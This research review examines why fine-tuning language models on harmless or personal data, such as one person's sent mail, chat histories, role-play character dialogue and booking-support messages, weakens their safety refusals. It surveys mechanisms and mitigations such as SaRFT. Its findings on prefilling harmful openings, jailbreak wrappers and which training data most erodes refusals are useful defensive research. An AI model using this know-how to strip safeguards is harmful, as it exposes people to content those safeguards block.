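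The inequality means that the update responds to some of the same input features as the safety-relevant weights. It doesn't show whether the update weakens refusals, because the size of an overlap has no sign, and an update that strengthened refusals would satisfy the inequality equally well. The proposition also guarantees almost nothing when $\sigma_{\min}(G)$ is close to zero, which can happen when the gradients for two tokens are nearly parallel. It is still a reason to doubt that harmless training leaves the safety-relevant weights unaffected.

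To supplement the proof, Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal features of Llama-2-7b-Chat to distinguish harmful prompts with safe replies from harmless material. When they applied the same classifiers to versions fine-tuned with LoRA, accuracy dropped by more than 10% at every layer. The drop shows that the adapters changed the features, but a new classifier trained on the changed features could still separate the two groups just as well. The result is therefore compatible with the finding that the signal for refusal remains.

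There is an obvious objection to any explanation based on overlap. If refusals depend on $d$ directions in a space of $n$ weights, a random update has only about $d/n$ of its squared length in those directions, and $n$ is in the billions. Unrelated training should nearly always miss. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, accept that it may miss at first and argue that it won't keep missing. The gradient changes as the weights change, so training follows a curved path. After a short training time $t$, the weights have moved by

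$$\theta(t) - \theta^* = -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,Hg + \dots$$

where $g$ is now the gradient of the fine-tuning loss with respect to all the weights, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how that gradient changes. Even if $g$ has no component in the sensitive directions, $Hg$ may have one, and the displacement there then grows as $t^2$. The damage grows as the square of the displacement, so it grows at least as fast as $t^4$ early in training. Doubling the training time would multiply it by 16. A model that behaved like this would seem stable for a while and then fail abruptly.

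The mathematics depends on $Hg$ pointing partly into the sensitive directions. Springer and colleagues assume this but could not check it, and they say calculating $Hg$ still takes too much compute. Their claim that the loss is inevitable therefore applies only to models and data that meet this condition.

Springer and colleagues tested a simpler overlap score on two small models and seven datasets. With full training, most of the datasets that did the greatest damage also had high scores. This is limited evidence about harmless data, because two of those datasets consisted of risky financial advice and bad medical advice, which are not benign in the ordinary sense. With LoRA, there was no clear relationship between the score and the damage. They suggest that adapters add new dominant directions that a measurement of the original model doesn't cover. Overlap remains a plausible reason that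 personal adapters weaken refusals, but this score doesn't work on them.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reports another correlation. As Qwen3-8B was trained on 5,000 Dolly examples, its weights drifted steadily along directions associated with harmful behavior, and its safety score dropped from about 5 to below 1. The two changes could have a common cause. The example may also be extreme, since the same model lost little safety in the experiments by Vishnubhotla and colleagues.

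### Harmless examples that resemble harmful ones

If overlap matters, some harmless examples should do more damage than others. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, looked for them with a standard approximation. One training step on an example $z$ reduces the loss on another example $z'$ by about

$$\eta\,\langle \nabla \ell(z),\, \nabla \ell(z') \rangle$$

If $z'$ is a harmful request with a harmful answer and this number is positive, training on $z$ makes the harmful answer more likely, whatever $z$ is about. He and colleagues ranked the examples in Alpaca and Dolly by this kind of similarity and, separately, based on the model's internal representation of each example. Then they trained Llama-2-7b-Chat on the top 100 and counted the AdvBench requests whose answers got the judge's worst score.

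| Source of the 100 examples | Random | Closest by gradient | Closest by representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 13.0% | 66.5% | 71.0% |
| Dolly | 8.2% | 53.3% | 31.8% |

For comparison, fine-tuning on 100 explicitly harmful examples gave 65.8%. The selected Alpaca examples also weakened refusals more than random ones did in Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B, although they were selected using Llama-2.

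Many of the dangerous examples were lists or arithmetic. Fine-tuning on 100 random Alpaca examples that asked for lists gave a rate of 39.4%, and 100 that asked for calculations gave 56.3%. When He and colleagues rewrote the replies in a random sample as lists, keeping the content the same, the rate rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. It is hard to see how numbering the items in an answer could bring its meaning closer to a harmful one, so "resemblance" here has little to do with subject matter.

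Similarity to harmful examples only partly explains the damage. Random Alpaca examples had a slightly negative similarity to harmful ones, averaging about −0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. By the approximation above, training on them should have made harmful answers a little less likely, but it raised the rate of harmful answers from 0% to 13.0%. When the Alpaca examples were ranked only by their gradient similarity to harmful ones, the bottom 100 did as much damage as the top 100. The ranking worked once He and colleagues also accounted for each example's similarity to a safe reply. On school mathematics, the ranking by representation was reversed, with harmful answer rates of 18.3% after training on the top 100 and 47.3% after training on the bottom 100.

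Later work supports the idea that some harmless examples weaken refusals more than others, but it doesn't always support this explanation. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* likewise attributes most of the damage to unusual examples. Bach and colleagues got a clear ordering of examples from gradient size alone, without comparing them to harmful data. Their high-gradient examples were mostly tasks with very short answers, far shorter than the model would have written.

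*When Safety Routing Breaks* tested the similarity account most directly, by training Llama-3.1-8B on the 100 Alpaca examples that should have conflicted least with safety. Unsafe answers still reached 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for random examples. With a different selection method and a version of the model that had extra refusal training, the examples chosen to conflict least led to more unsafe answers than random ones (70.6% against 63.4%). He and colleagues had found only 3.8% unsafe answers after training Llama-2 on their lowest-ranked Alpaca examples. Both studies used the same number of epochs, batch size and learning rate, so the results probably differ because of the models, the test requests or the judges. The choice of examples clearly affects how much refusals weaken, but avoiding the examples that seem most likely to weaken them doesn't reliably prevent it.

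### A few directions inside the model

Arditi and colleagues found that each of 13 open chat models, with up to 72 billion parameters, had a single direction in its internal states that controls refusal. Removing this direction stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, while adding it made them refuse harmless ones, including a question about the health benefits of yoga.

Fine-tuning moves this direction. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) tracked it in three models over ten epochs of training on dialogue and logic problems, and found that it drifted steadily in all of them, fastest near the start. *RefusalGuard* distinguishes several possible kinds of damage. The internal states that harmful requests produce could move away from the region that triggers refusal, or the region itself could rotate. The states could also bunch near the region's edge, so that the model still refuses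 but a small further change would make it comply. A refusal rate measured after training would not reveal this last kind of damage.

There is also evidence that very small adapters can control refusals. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) found that a rank-1 adapter was enough to teach refusals to models specialized in step-by-step reasoning. However, they added refusals rather than removing them, and they report that the method lost its advantage on ordinary instruction-tuned models.

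If refusing depends on one direction, an error in that direction can affect all harmful requests at once, whereas knowledge of chemistry or history has no comparable single point of failure. The low dimension therefore explains why damage would be serious, but not why ordinary training would disturb that one direction. Explaining that still requires the overlap described above or some reason why ordinary replies act on refusals in particular.

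### The first few tokens

Training on harmless examples may weaken refusals because a refusal depends largely on the first few words of the reply. Llama-2-7b-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the HEx-PHI requests. Qi, Panda and colleagues compared aligned models with their base versions, token by token, on harmful answers. The two differed greatly in the probabilities they gave to the first few tokens and much less after that. The researchers call this shallow safety alignment. When they started Llama-2-7b-Chat's reply with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the model produced harmful content in 42.1% of cases.

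Safety training does little to teach a model to stop once it has begun a harmful reply. People who write example refusals put the refusal at the start, and they don't naturally write replies that begin to help with a crime and then stop. Reinforcement learning scores replies that the model itself produces, and once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening from which it could learn to recover. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) traces the pattern to a training signal that fades at later positions in the reply. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves a theorem to the same effect for gradient descent on a base model.

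If refusals are this shallow, harmless training can weaken them much more easily, because every training example has an opening and hardly any open with an apology. He and colleagues suggest that this would also explain the experiment with rewritten lists, because a model that has learned to start its replies with "1." has learned to start them with something other than "I'm sorry".

Qi, Panda and colleagues tested the idea by changing the fine-tuning objective to strongly discourage shifts in the probabilities of the first five tokens and only weakly discourage shifts for later tokens. Ordinary training on SAMSum raised Llama-2-7b-Chat's rate of harmful answers on HEx-PHI from 1.5% to 23.4%. With the new objective, the rate was 3.2%, and the model summarized dialogues almost as well. When the model was fine-tuned on a dataset of database queries instead, the rate was 15.4% with ordinary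 training and 3.2% with the new objective.

This experiment is the best evidence for any of the explanations, because it tests the supposed cause by changing it. It isn't conclusive, though. A refusal has to appear in the opening tokens, so holding those tokens in place might prevent the loss even if its cause lay elsewhere in the model. The size of the original effect also varied. Gemma-1.1-7B barely lost any refusals on the same datasets, so the new objective had little to prevent. School mathematics raised Llama-2's rate only to 3.3%, although He and colleagues had measured 41.0% on AdvBench after training the same model on 100 random problems from the same collection. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that the evidence for shallow alignment comes from selected models and settings.

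Most emails open with a greeting or go straight to the point. If this explanation is right, an adapter trained on someone's sent mail should learn to begin that way after almost any instruction, including a harmful one. But the first token doesn't determine whether the rest of the reply is harmful.

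## Emails, chats and documents as training examples

Supervised fine-tuning needs a prompt for every target reply, but a folder of sent mail holds only the replies. People supply the missing prompts in different ways, and their choice affects what the model learns about refusing requests.

### From sent mail to an adapter

The email assistant Panza is the best-documented case. Nicolicioiu and colleagues have an aligned model, such as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, write an instruction for each email, then train the same model on the pairs of instructions and emails. They ask it to summarize the email "in an imperative form", in at most three sentences, so that someone else could write the same message from the summary. For example, one email becomes an instruction to write to Cheryl, tell her that her proposal looks good and suggest a chat tomorrow.

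Each prompt also begins with a standing instruction to act as an email assistant writing in the user's style, and to answer nonsensical instructions with "Sorry, but I don't get it." Since every target is a real email, training never reinforces that reply.

A fifth of each person's emails is reserved for testing, which leaves between 120 and about 590 for training. Nicolicioiu and colleagues compared changing every weight, adding a LoRA adapter, and adding a RoSA adapter, which combines a low-rank adapter with sparse changes to individual weights. RoSA performed as well as changing every weight and generally captured people's style better than LoRA. The adapters for Llama-3 worked best with seven passes through the data, or roughly 100 to 520 updates in batches of eight. Wang and colleagues' control runs, which left refusals almost intact, used 300 updates, which is within that range.

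General-knowledge scores give another hint of how heavy this training is. Llama-3 scored 67.1% on the MMLU exam before training, and between 65.3% and 65.6% after training on the mail of a volunteer called David. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, training on 100 Alpaca examples destroyed most of Llama-3.1's refusals and lowered its MMLU score by 14 points, so Panza's training looks light by comparison. But David's run was one of the lightest, and the Llama-3 adapters for at least five of the other people used a learning rate ten times as high. A model can also lose refusals while keeping its general knowledge, so this result is only mildly reassuring.

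### How much mail it takes

Fewer than 100 emails are generally enough for a convincing imitation, according to Nicolicioiu and colleagues. They trained models for five people on 25 to 150 emails each and compared the wording using BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with the real email. Models trained on 25 emails scored about 90% as high as models trained on the full archive, and the difference had almost disappeared by 75 to 100 emails. The match in overall style stayed somewhat lower, at around 0.8, compared with 0.92 for the full archives.

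They also asked people who knew the authors to pick out suspicious emails. These readers suspected 3 of 15 genuine emails, 6 of 15 from models trained on 75 messages, 6 of 15 from models trained on most of the archive, and 11 of 15 from Llama-3 without fine-tuning. The samples are tiny, but the findings fit the other results.

Training on a small dataset can still be intensive. Nicolicioiu and colleagues trained on 25 emails for 11 passes, at ten times their usual learning rate. A small archive is less likely to contain a message that weakens refusals, but with these settings the model would train on any such message 11 times.

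### Conversations

Chats and interviews already contain prompts, because each reply follows something another person said. *Language-Based Digital Twins for Elderly Cognitive Assistance* (Hosseini, Mahoor and Dodge, 2026) uses recorded conversations with five people aged 77 to 83 to build "digital twins", models that imitate a particular person. The aim is to track early signs of cognitive decline through the way someone talks.

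Hosseini and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini on examples in the usual chat format. The system message tells the model to imitate the person, and the user message contains the interviewer's question and details such as the participant's ID, age and gender. The target is the person's actual answer, with added codes for pauses and speaking speed. In one version of their test, a classifier matched 44% of the fine-tuned model's answers to the right person, compared with 49% of the real answers and 20% of the answers from GPT without fine-tuning. Guessing among the five people would also give 20%. The ID in each prompt suggests that a single model may imitate all five, though the researchers don't say so. If it does, it is a close substitute for a personal adapter but not an example of one.

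Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?*, made AI twins of 710 people who had talked to strangers on video calls, and trained a single rank-16 LoRA adapter on all of those people's own turns. Twins using the adapter repeated a whole sentence in 74% of simulated calls, compared with 6% for the same 27-billion-parameter model without it. The people themselves never did this in the real calls. If a personal adapter trained on speech had the same effect, the model might give useless answers to harmful requests without refusing them, and a safety test would need to distinguish those answers from refusals.

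### Who trains on one person's data in late 2026

Outside research, the clearest example is WeClone, an open tool for making a "digital avatar" from someone's chat history. Beam's undated profile, *xming521/WeClone*, lists about 18,000 GitHub stars and a code change 11 days earlier, so the project was still active when the profile was written. WeClone trains LoRA adapters on models such as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, according to SourcePulse's *WeClone by xming521*.

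WeClone's *Data Preprocessing* guide describes how the software turns chats into training examples. It merges messages that one person sends in quick succession, then matches questions with answers. It also strips out phone numbers, ID numbers, email addresses and links, and deletes any sentence containing a word on the user's block list. These filters protect privacy, but a long block list could also remove many messages on sensitive subjects.

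Individuals also do this on their own. chenyijiu published *qwen2.5-7b-lora-4-bit*, an adapter for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on one user's WeChat messages. zwischenzugs' *Fine-Tuning an AI* provides a script that uses a rented graphics card to fine-tune a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on the reader's sent mail. Nicolicioiu and colleagues released Panza's code under an open license and published a revised account of the system in 2026.

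Personal documents can also supply the training examples. *TwinLlama 3.1 8B Clean* is a rank-16 adapter trained on instruction and response pairs drawn from its developer's own technical writing. The developer had retired an earlier version trained on private chats. The adapter is applied to the base version of Llama 3.1, which refused hardly any requests to begin with, so finding the adapted model compliant would not show what effect the personal data had.

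Commercial email assistants are harder to classify. Fyxer advertises that it learns a user's voice from the sent folder, but does not say in its description whether it trains any weights to do this. Shortwave's Ghostwriter feature finds relevant past emails, puts them in the prompt and uses fine-tuned models, according to ZenML's *Building an AI-Powered Email Writing Assistant with Personalized Style Matching* (2024). Those models may well be the same for every customer.

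Some recent research also avoids training. Hong and Li (2026), in *Personalized Language Models for One-to-Many Private Communications*, predicted the replies of eight Enron employees with GPT-5.6-terra without changing its weights. Du, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *TwinVoice*, put people's Telegram histories in the prompt instead of training on them. So the documented cases of training weights on one person's data come from researchers and hobbyists. Companies may do it as well, but these product descriptions don't show whether they do.

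### How personal data differ from an assistant's training data

People almost never refuse requests the way an aligned model does, by explaining that the request could cause harm and offering to help with something safer. General instruction datasets include some responses of this kind, about one example in 27 in the unfiltered Alpaca set, but a person's sent emails contain almost none.

The voice is also different. When asked to tell two people about free afternoons next week, Llama-3 wrote a full paragraph, including a line hoping the email found them well. The version trained on David's mail wrote two plain sentences and signed them "David". Raters who saw a mixture of emails identified the ones from ordinary Llama-3 with 98% accuracy, so the training clearly replaces the assistant's manner. Refusals are part of that manner and might fade with it, but a model could also learn to write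 emails like David and still refuse like an assistant. Experiments with models trained to speak as fictional characters test this better.

Raw text may have no prompt, since a diary entry or an essay doesn't reply to anyone. Krabbe and Shi (2026), in *Do Personality-Tuned LLMs Make Better Social Agents?*, used forum posts to train models on personality types. The posts contained no dialogues, so the researchers added a separate collection of everyday conversations, which made up about 13% of the final data.

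Training on the bare text, without chat markers, repeats the first stage of a model's training. The likely effect on refusals is unclear. An update most affects inputs that resemble the training examples, and a bare diary entry looks less like a harmful request than an instruction to write an email does, which should limit the damage. But the training also teaches the model to continue text as a base model does, and base models don't reliably refuse.

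Finally, private messages cover subjects where an aligned model may give a refusal some real probability, such as a relative's drinking, a prescription, an affair or a furious complaint about a neighbor. As the gradient showed, training on a reply pushes down a refusal in proportion to the probability the model gives it, so these messages should do more direct damage than ones about meetings. Panza's archives may understate the problem, because six of the nine contain mainly business mail. Panza also needs an aligned model to summarize each email, and if that model declined to summarize an explicit one, its refusal could end up in the data as the prompt.

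However, small open models may refuse less often than one would expect. Iofinova, Jovanovic and Alistarh (2025), in *It's Time to Act on the Risk of Efficient Personalized Text Generation*, asked five models to write four letters that a scammer or bully could use, including a confession to stealing from a friend's wallet and a request that a friend send money through a dubious website. Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini wrote all four without fine-tuning. In the researchers' judgment, only Claude 3.5 Haiku had meaningful safeguards.

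These three researchers also worked on Panza, and they warn that someone who trains a model to imitate a person may break its safety training "incidentally". They didn't measure this. They show versions of the confession letter written by models trained on two Enron employees' mail, but ordinary Llama-3 wrote the letter too, so these versions aren't evidence that the training removed a refusal.

### Whether a social "no" could preserve refusals

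People sometimes decline things in their messages. David once turned down an invitation from Ernie because he was saving his energy for administrative work. Fine-tuning on a few hundred messages like this might preserve a model's tendency to say no.

With Panza's method, emails that decline a request almost certainly wouldn't teach the model to refuse. When David turns Ernie down, the training prompt is an instruction to write to Ernie and decline, and the target is the email that does this, so the model learns to do what its user asked. This format makes every email an example of carrying out an instruction, whatever the email is about.

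The result is different when the prompt is the incoming message, as in WeClone's data or the Enron exchanges that Hong and Li used. Ernie's invitation is then the request, and the model learns to decline it. This might help preserve the model's refusals if refusing depends mostly on the first few words of a reply, since "Sorry, I can't make it on Friday" starts much like an aligned model's refusal.

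There are good reasons to doubt that learning a person's social refusals would help a model refuse harmful requests, though. Most social refusals are about time, money or energy, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports that models represent "I can't" and "I shouldn't" somewhat differently. Training also teaches the model which requests to decline. If a person turns down dinners and accepts work, their data gives the model no reason to refuse a request for malware, which resembles a work request more than a dinner invitation. Even if the habit of refusing did carry over, it might be weak. A model that declines to write a phishing email because it is busy this week might write it if asked again next week.

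### An invented archive of 2,000 messages

An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice of prompt could matter. Suppose someone has sent 2,000 messages, declining something in 120 of them and discussing sensitive subjects in 60. Five messages are in both groups, such as one telling a cousin that he can't have some leftover painkillers.

| Messages | Number | With a written instruction as the prompt, the model learns to | With the incoming message as the prompt, the model learns to |
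|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 1,825 | Write what the user asks for | Answer a contact |
| Declining something ordinary | 115 | Write the "no" that the user asks for | Turn down a contact |
| Sensitive, not declining | 55 | Write something it might have refused | Answer something it might have refused |
| Declining something sensitive | 5 | Write the "no" that the user asks for | Turn down a risky request |

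In the first case, with written instructions, suppose the aligned model would open with "Sorry" with probability 0.3 on 15 of the 55 sensitive messages and 0.001 on everything else. Suppose also that the messages are emails, none of which opens with "Sorry". With a step of size 1, the 15 sensitive messages lower the score of "Sorry" by 15 × 0.3 = 4.5, and the other 1,985 lower it by about 2. Less than 1% of the archive therefore accounts for about 70% of the direct pressure against refusing, and the 120 messages that decline something don't offset any of it.

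Now suppose that the incoming messages serve as prompts and that the archive consists of chats, in which people skip the greeting. Of the 120 declining replies, 40 begin with "Sorry", a word to which the model had given a probability of 0.1 in all 120 cases. Each of the 40 raises the word's score by 0.9, or 36 in total. The other 80 lower it by 8, the 15 sensitive messages lower it by 4.5 as before, and the remaining 1,865 lower it by about 1.9. The net change is an increase of about 22, because the declining replies as a group raise the score by more than the other messages lower it.

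These sums use the starting probabilities, which would change during training. They also leave out how training on harmless requests affects the model's responses to harmful ones, which is probably the larger effect. Deleting the 15 sensitive messages, which account for most of the direct pressure, might therefore still leave most of the damage.

The example suggests that an adapter trained on written instructions should get no protection from the person's social refusals. One trained on incoming messages should apologize more often, including after some harmful requests, so a search for refusal phrases would overstate its safety. The five messages that turn down something risky are most likely to preserve real refusals, because they give a reason for caution along with the refusal. But they make up only one message in 400, far below the rate in unfiltered Alpaca.

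A researcher could test this by training adapters on the same archive in both formats, with and without the messages that decline requests, and having a judge model score their answers to a standard list of harmful requests. At Panza's usual speed, each adapter would take less than an hour to train.

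## Refusal loss in models trained on one character's or one company's conversations

The closest published substitute for a safety test of many personal adapters uses fictional characters. In *Beware of Your Po!*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 95 copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each to talk like one character, mostly from film and television, and measured how often the copies refused harmful requests. Another study trained small chat models on real customer-support messages about bookings, from many people rather than one.

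### One model per character

The training data came from RoleBench, which Wang, Peng and colleagues (2023) built mostly with OpenAI's models and described in *RoleLLM*. GPT-4 answered about 1,500 general instructions in each character's voice, and GPT-3.5 wrote about 200 more questions and answers on each English-speaking character's knowledge and story. Most of the tasks are mundane. In one, Hannibal Lecter counts the items in a list of fruit and calls the user "my dear". The RoleLLM researchers deleted any reply in which GPT declined to answer or revealed that it was a language model. Like a folder of sent mail, the data therefore contain no examples of an assistant refusing.

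Zhao and colleagues trained for one pass in batches of 32, which is about 50 updates if they used all of a character's data. The average refusal rate on AdvBench fell from 98.46% to 74.78%, so on average a model did not refuse about 131 of the 520 requests, up from 8. The models' average role-play score, which measures word overlap with reference replies, improved from 19.6 to 27.3.

This is a big loss for AdvBench, where Llama-2 still refused almost every prompt after Qi and colleagues trained it on Alpaca. Some of RoleBench's general instructions come from Alpaca too, so the character's voice may have added to the loss, but the models and the scoring also differed.

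Zhao and colleagues' scores need careful interpretation because they had GPT-4o judge only whether an answer "explicitly rejects" the question. Any other answer counts against the model, even if it is useless to a criminal. For example, they asked the Gaston model (the villain of *Beauty and the Beast*) what would happen if someone gave their mother bleach to drink. The answer was a joke about the idea and a boast that no one drinks like Gaston, which is terrible but doesn't help anyone commit a poisoning. The original model didn't refuse either, but gave an appropriate warning that bleach could be fatal.

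Refusals can also be missed when a model writes in an unusual voice. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) reports that keyword matching undercounts refusals in fine-tuned models, by an amount that depends on their style. A judge model should do better than keywords, but it might still miss a refusal written in the voice of a character like Freddy Krueger.

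### Villains and everyone else

Refusal rates varied widely between characters. The Freddy Krueger model refused 23.5% of harmful requests and the Gaston model 44.7%, compared with 88.9% for Stephen Hawking and 94.0% for Queen Catherine. Zhao and colleagues don't say which list of requests they used for these four figures. None of the figures corresponds to a whole number of AdvBench's 520 requests, so they aren't directly comparable with the AdvBench average. The original model refused between 91.4% and 98.5% of requests on the three lists used in the study, so the Queen Catherine model had lost little or none of its tendency to refuse.

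Chance can't explain a range this wide. The largest gap Fraser and colleagues found between repeated runs was nine points, and the gap between Freddy Krueger and Queen Catherine is about 70. But the five-point difference between Hawking and Queen Catherine could easily be noise.

Training on villains' dialogue may weaken refusals more than training on other characters' dialogue. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) found that safety training makes models worse at portraying villains convincingly. If so, an aligned model gives a low probability to what a convincing villain would say, and training has to change the model more to make it likely. In *The Rise of Darkness*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of villains by labeling 21 of RoleBench's 95 English-speaking characters as villains and training Llama-3-8B on mixtures with between 0% and 50% villain dialogue. Scores for avoiding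 offensive and biased content fell steadily as the share of villain dialogue rose. These scores come from multiple-choice questions, so they measure the model's judgments and don't directly measure its refusals.

But villains probably don't account for the whole loss. Zhao and colleagues classed four of the ten characters in their more detailed experiments as mainly negative. That is 40%, compared with 22% of the full set of 95 by Tang and colleagues' count. If villains caused most of the loss, models trained on the ten characters should have refused noticeably less often than models trained on the 95. With full training, they refused slightly more often, at 76.4% on AdvBench compared with 74.8%. Ten characters are a small sample, and the two groups of researchers may have classified characters differently, but the averages don't suggest that the ordinary characters were safe. The study's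 opening example is Po, the good-natured hero of *Kung Fu Panda*, whose playful tone the model adopts while justifying something harmful.

### Three model families

The ten-character experiments also covered Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and compared full training with rank-32 LoRA adapters. The table gives the average refusal rate over AdvBench, HEx-PHI and a sample from BeaverTails. SaRFT is the remedy Zhao and colleagues propose.

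| Model | Before | Full training | LoRA | Full training with SaRFT | LoRA with SaRFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.1% | 73.0% | 83.3% | 87.1% | 93.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.3% | 81.3% | 83.0% | 92.0% | 92.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.1% | 91.4% | 85.7% | 95.2% | 97.0% |

For personal adapters, the LoRA column matters most. All three models lost between 11 and 13 points, a much narrower range than with full training. Compared with full training, LoRA roughly halved the loss for Llama, made little difference for Qwen and about doubled the loss for Gemma. The LoRA runs used a learning rate ten times as high, which is normal for LoRA, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training fewer weights.

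Zhao and colleagues also tried five jailbreaks, which are techniques for disguising or wrapping a harmful request so that the model answers it. Full training lowered Llama's average refusal rate under these attacks from 78.8% to 46.1%, but Qwen's rose slightly, from 45.6% to 47.3%, and Gemma's from 30.4% to 35.9%. Some of the attacks hide the request in a cipher or in code, and the researchers suggest that the models had become worse at decoding it. The higher rates may therefore reflect a failure to understand the requests rather than a greater tendency to refuse harmful ones.

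### How SaRFT works

SaRFT, or Safety-Aware Role-Play Fine-Tuning, first looks for the training examples that are most likely to weaken refusals for a particular character. It does this by giving the original model three different standing instructions:

1. none at all, which gives the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$;
2. the character's profile, with an instruction to stay in character, which gives $\pi_{\text{role}}$;
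3. the same profile plus an instruction to answer everything regardless of morality or law, which gives $\pi_{\text{unsafe}}$.

No training has happened yet. For each example, with prompt $x$ and reply $y$, SaRFT calculates two scores:

$$s_{\text{role}} = \log \pi_{\text{role}}(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

$$s_{\text{unsafe}} = \log \pi_{\text{unsafe}}(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

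It flags the example as harmful if $s_{\text{unsafe}}$ is larger than $s_{\text{role}}$. The reference model appears in both scores and cancels out, so the rule flags a reply whenever adding the unsafe instructions makes that reply more likely.

SaRFT doesn't delete the flagged examples. It trains on everything, but adds a penalty:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda L_{\text{KL}}$$

$L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual fine-tuning loss over all the data. $L_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the model's predictions on the flagged examples have moved from the original model's, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. The model can still learn Gaston's swagger from a flagged reply, but the penalty limits how far its predictions move.

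The rule flagged 41.3% of Gaston's examples and 40.4% of Freddy Krueger's, compared with 27.2% of Queen Catherine's and 19.7% of Stephen Hawking's. The flagged share separates the villains from the other two, but it doesn't reliably rank the characters within either pair. For example, Gaston had a higher flagged share than Freddy Krueger, but Freddy Krueger's model refused far less often.

SaRFT works on these characters. With LoRA, it recovered about 10 of the 12 points that Llama had lost, and the model kept about four-fifths of its improvement in role-play. But choosing the right examples seems to matter less than the penalty. Zhao and colleagues repeated the full-training experiment on Llama, replacing the flagged examples with the same number of randomly chosen ones. The average refusal rate was 82.9%, compared with 73.0% for ordinary training and 87.1% for SaRFT. So about 70% of the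 benefit came from holding the model close to its original behavior on a random part of the data.

Another complication is that Zhao and colleagues set $\lambda$ separately for each character. In the LoRA experiments on Llama it was 1 for Freddy Krueger and Gaston, 0.5 for Deadpool and Dr. Frank-N-Furter, 0.25 for Hawking and 0 for the other five. At 0 the penalty disappears and SaRFT is ordinary fine-tuning (unless the published zeros are small numbers rounded down). If the researchers picked these values using the test results, the reported gains are somewhat inflated. Someone using the method on their own email would have to choose $\lambda$ without knowing which of these characters their writing most resembles.

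### Booking-support messages

Fine-tuning on real messages weakened refusals even more. In *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, Choudhari and Singh (2026) trained open chat models of up to 8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs of messages from booking support. They trained one version of each model on messages without personal details, a second on messages with personal details, and a third on messages with personal details and the speakers' roles swapped.

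Before this training, the models gave what Choudhari and Singh call a strong refusal to an average of 42.6% of the SORRY-Bench requests. Afterwards, the average was below 10%. Many of the new answers complied with the harmful request. The damage was worst when the training messages contained personal details.

The starting rate looks low partly because of what SORRY-Bench covers. According to Fraser and colleagues, its four broad areas are hate speech, help with crimes, potentially inappropriate topics such as fake news, and advice that a model may not be qualified to give, such as medical or legal advice. Some of the lost refusals may therefore concern questions about medication rather than bombs. The headline figure is also an average over several models, whose refusal rates may have fallen by different amounts.

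The models trained on personal details also leaked them. At least ten percent of their answers were both harmful and contained personal details. Choudhari and Singh then asked philosophical questions unrelated to travel or reservations. The fine-tuned models often steered the answer back to bookings, and the ones trained on personal details sometimes gave out sensitive identifiers. Disclosing these identifiers clearly fails the standard of contextual privacy, under which information should flow only as its original setting allows.

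Swapping the roles reduced the leaks but did not reliably restore refusals. Presumably the swap trains the model to produce the other speaker's side of the conversation, so the target replies contain different details. That can't eliminate leaks if models also memorize their inputs, and *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that details that appeared only in the inputs could still come out later. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) reports that leakage from fine-tuning generally increases with model size and varies between model families.

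It is less clear why names and phone numbers in the training data weaken refusals of requests unrelated to privacy. One possibility is that an aligned model already tends to refuse to disclose someone's details. Training on replies that disclose them would then reduce refusals directly, as training on other sensitive messages does. Another possibility is that identifiers are hard to predict. A model can guess that a support agent will write "Your booking is confirmed", but not the reference number that follows, so these examples have large gradients. Bach and colleagues found that high-gradient examples do the most damage. If the first explanation is right, replacing each real name with an invented one wouldn't help much, but using the same placeholder every time might be enough if the second is right.

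Choudhari and Singh conclude that removing personal details is a safety measure as well as a legal requirement. A company can easily remove them, because its support assistant doesn't need details about last year's customers. This is harder for an individual. Tools such as WeClone already strip out phone numbers and addresses, but someone who wants an assistant that writes to their sister by name can't remove every personal detail without losing much of what they wanted the assistant for.

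### What carries over to a real user

Neither study used one real person's messages. The table compares their data with those of the Panza email assistant, which did.

| | Character models | Booking models | Panza |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the target replies | GPT models imitating a character | Real support messages | One person's sent mail |
| Training examples per model | About 1,700 | 5,000 | About 120 to 590 |
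| Largest model tested | 9 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters | About 8 billion parameters |

The results for villains apply least to ordinary users, because very few people write like Freddy Krueger, and emails about meetings don't push a model towards cruelty. The Hawking and Queen Catherine results are a better guide, and they suggest a small loss of refusals. But people also send furious complaints and cruel jokes to their friends, so a few years of unfiltered private chats may resemble the dialogue of Stifler, the foul-mouthed party host of *American Pie*.

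The lack of refusals does carry over to one person's data, and *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) suggests how much that could matter. Game developers at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, also trained models to play characters, using dialogues in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet took the character's part. Some of the simulated players in these dialogues sent the character adversarial messages. After training, the 8-billion-parameter model's safety score on an adversarial test rose from 42.5 to 73.5, so learning to speak as someone else need not weaken a model's safety. But Claude's replies could show the model how a character turns down a hostile request, and a person's sent messages rarely include such refusals.

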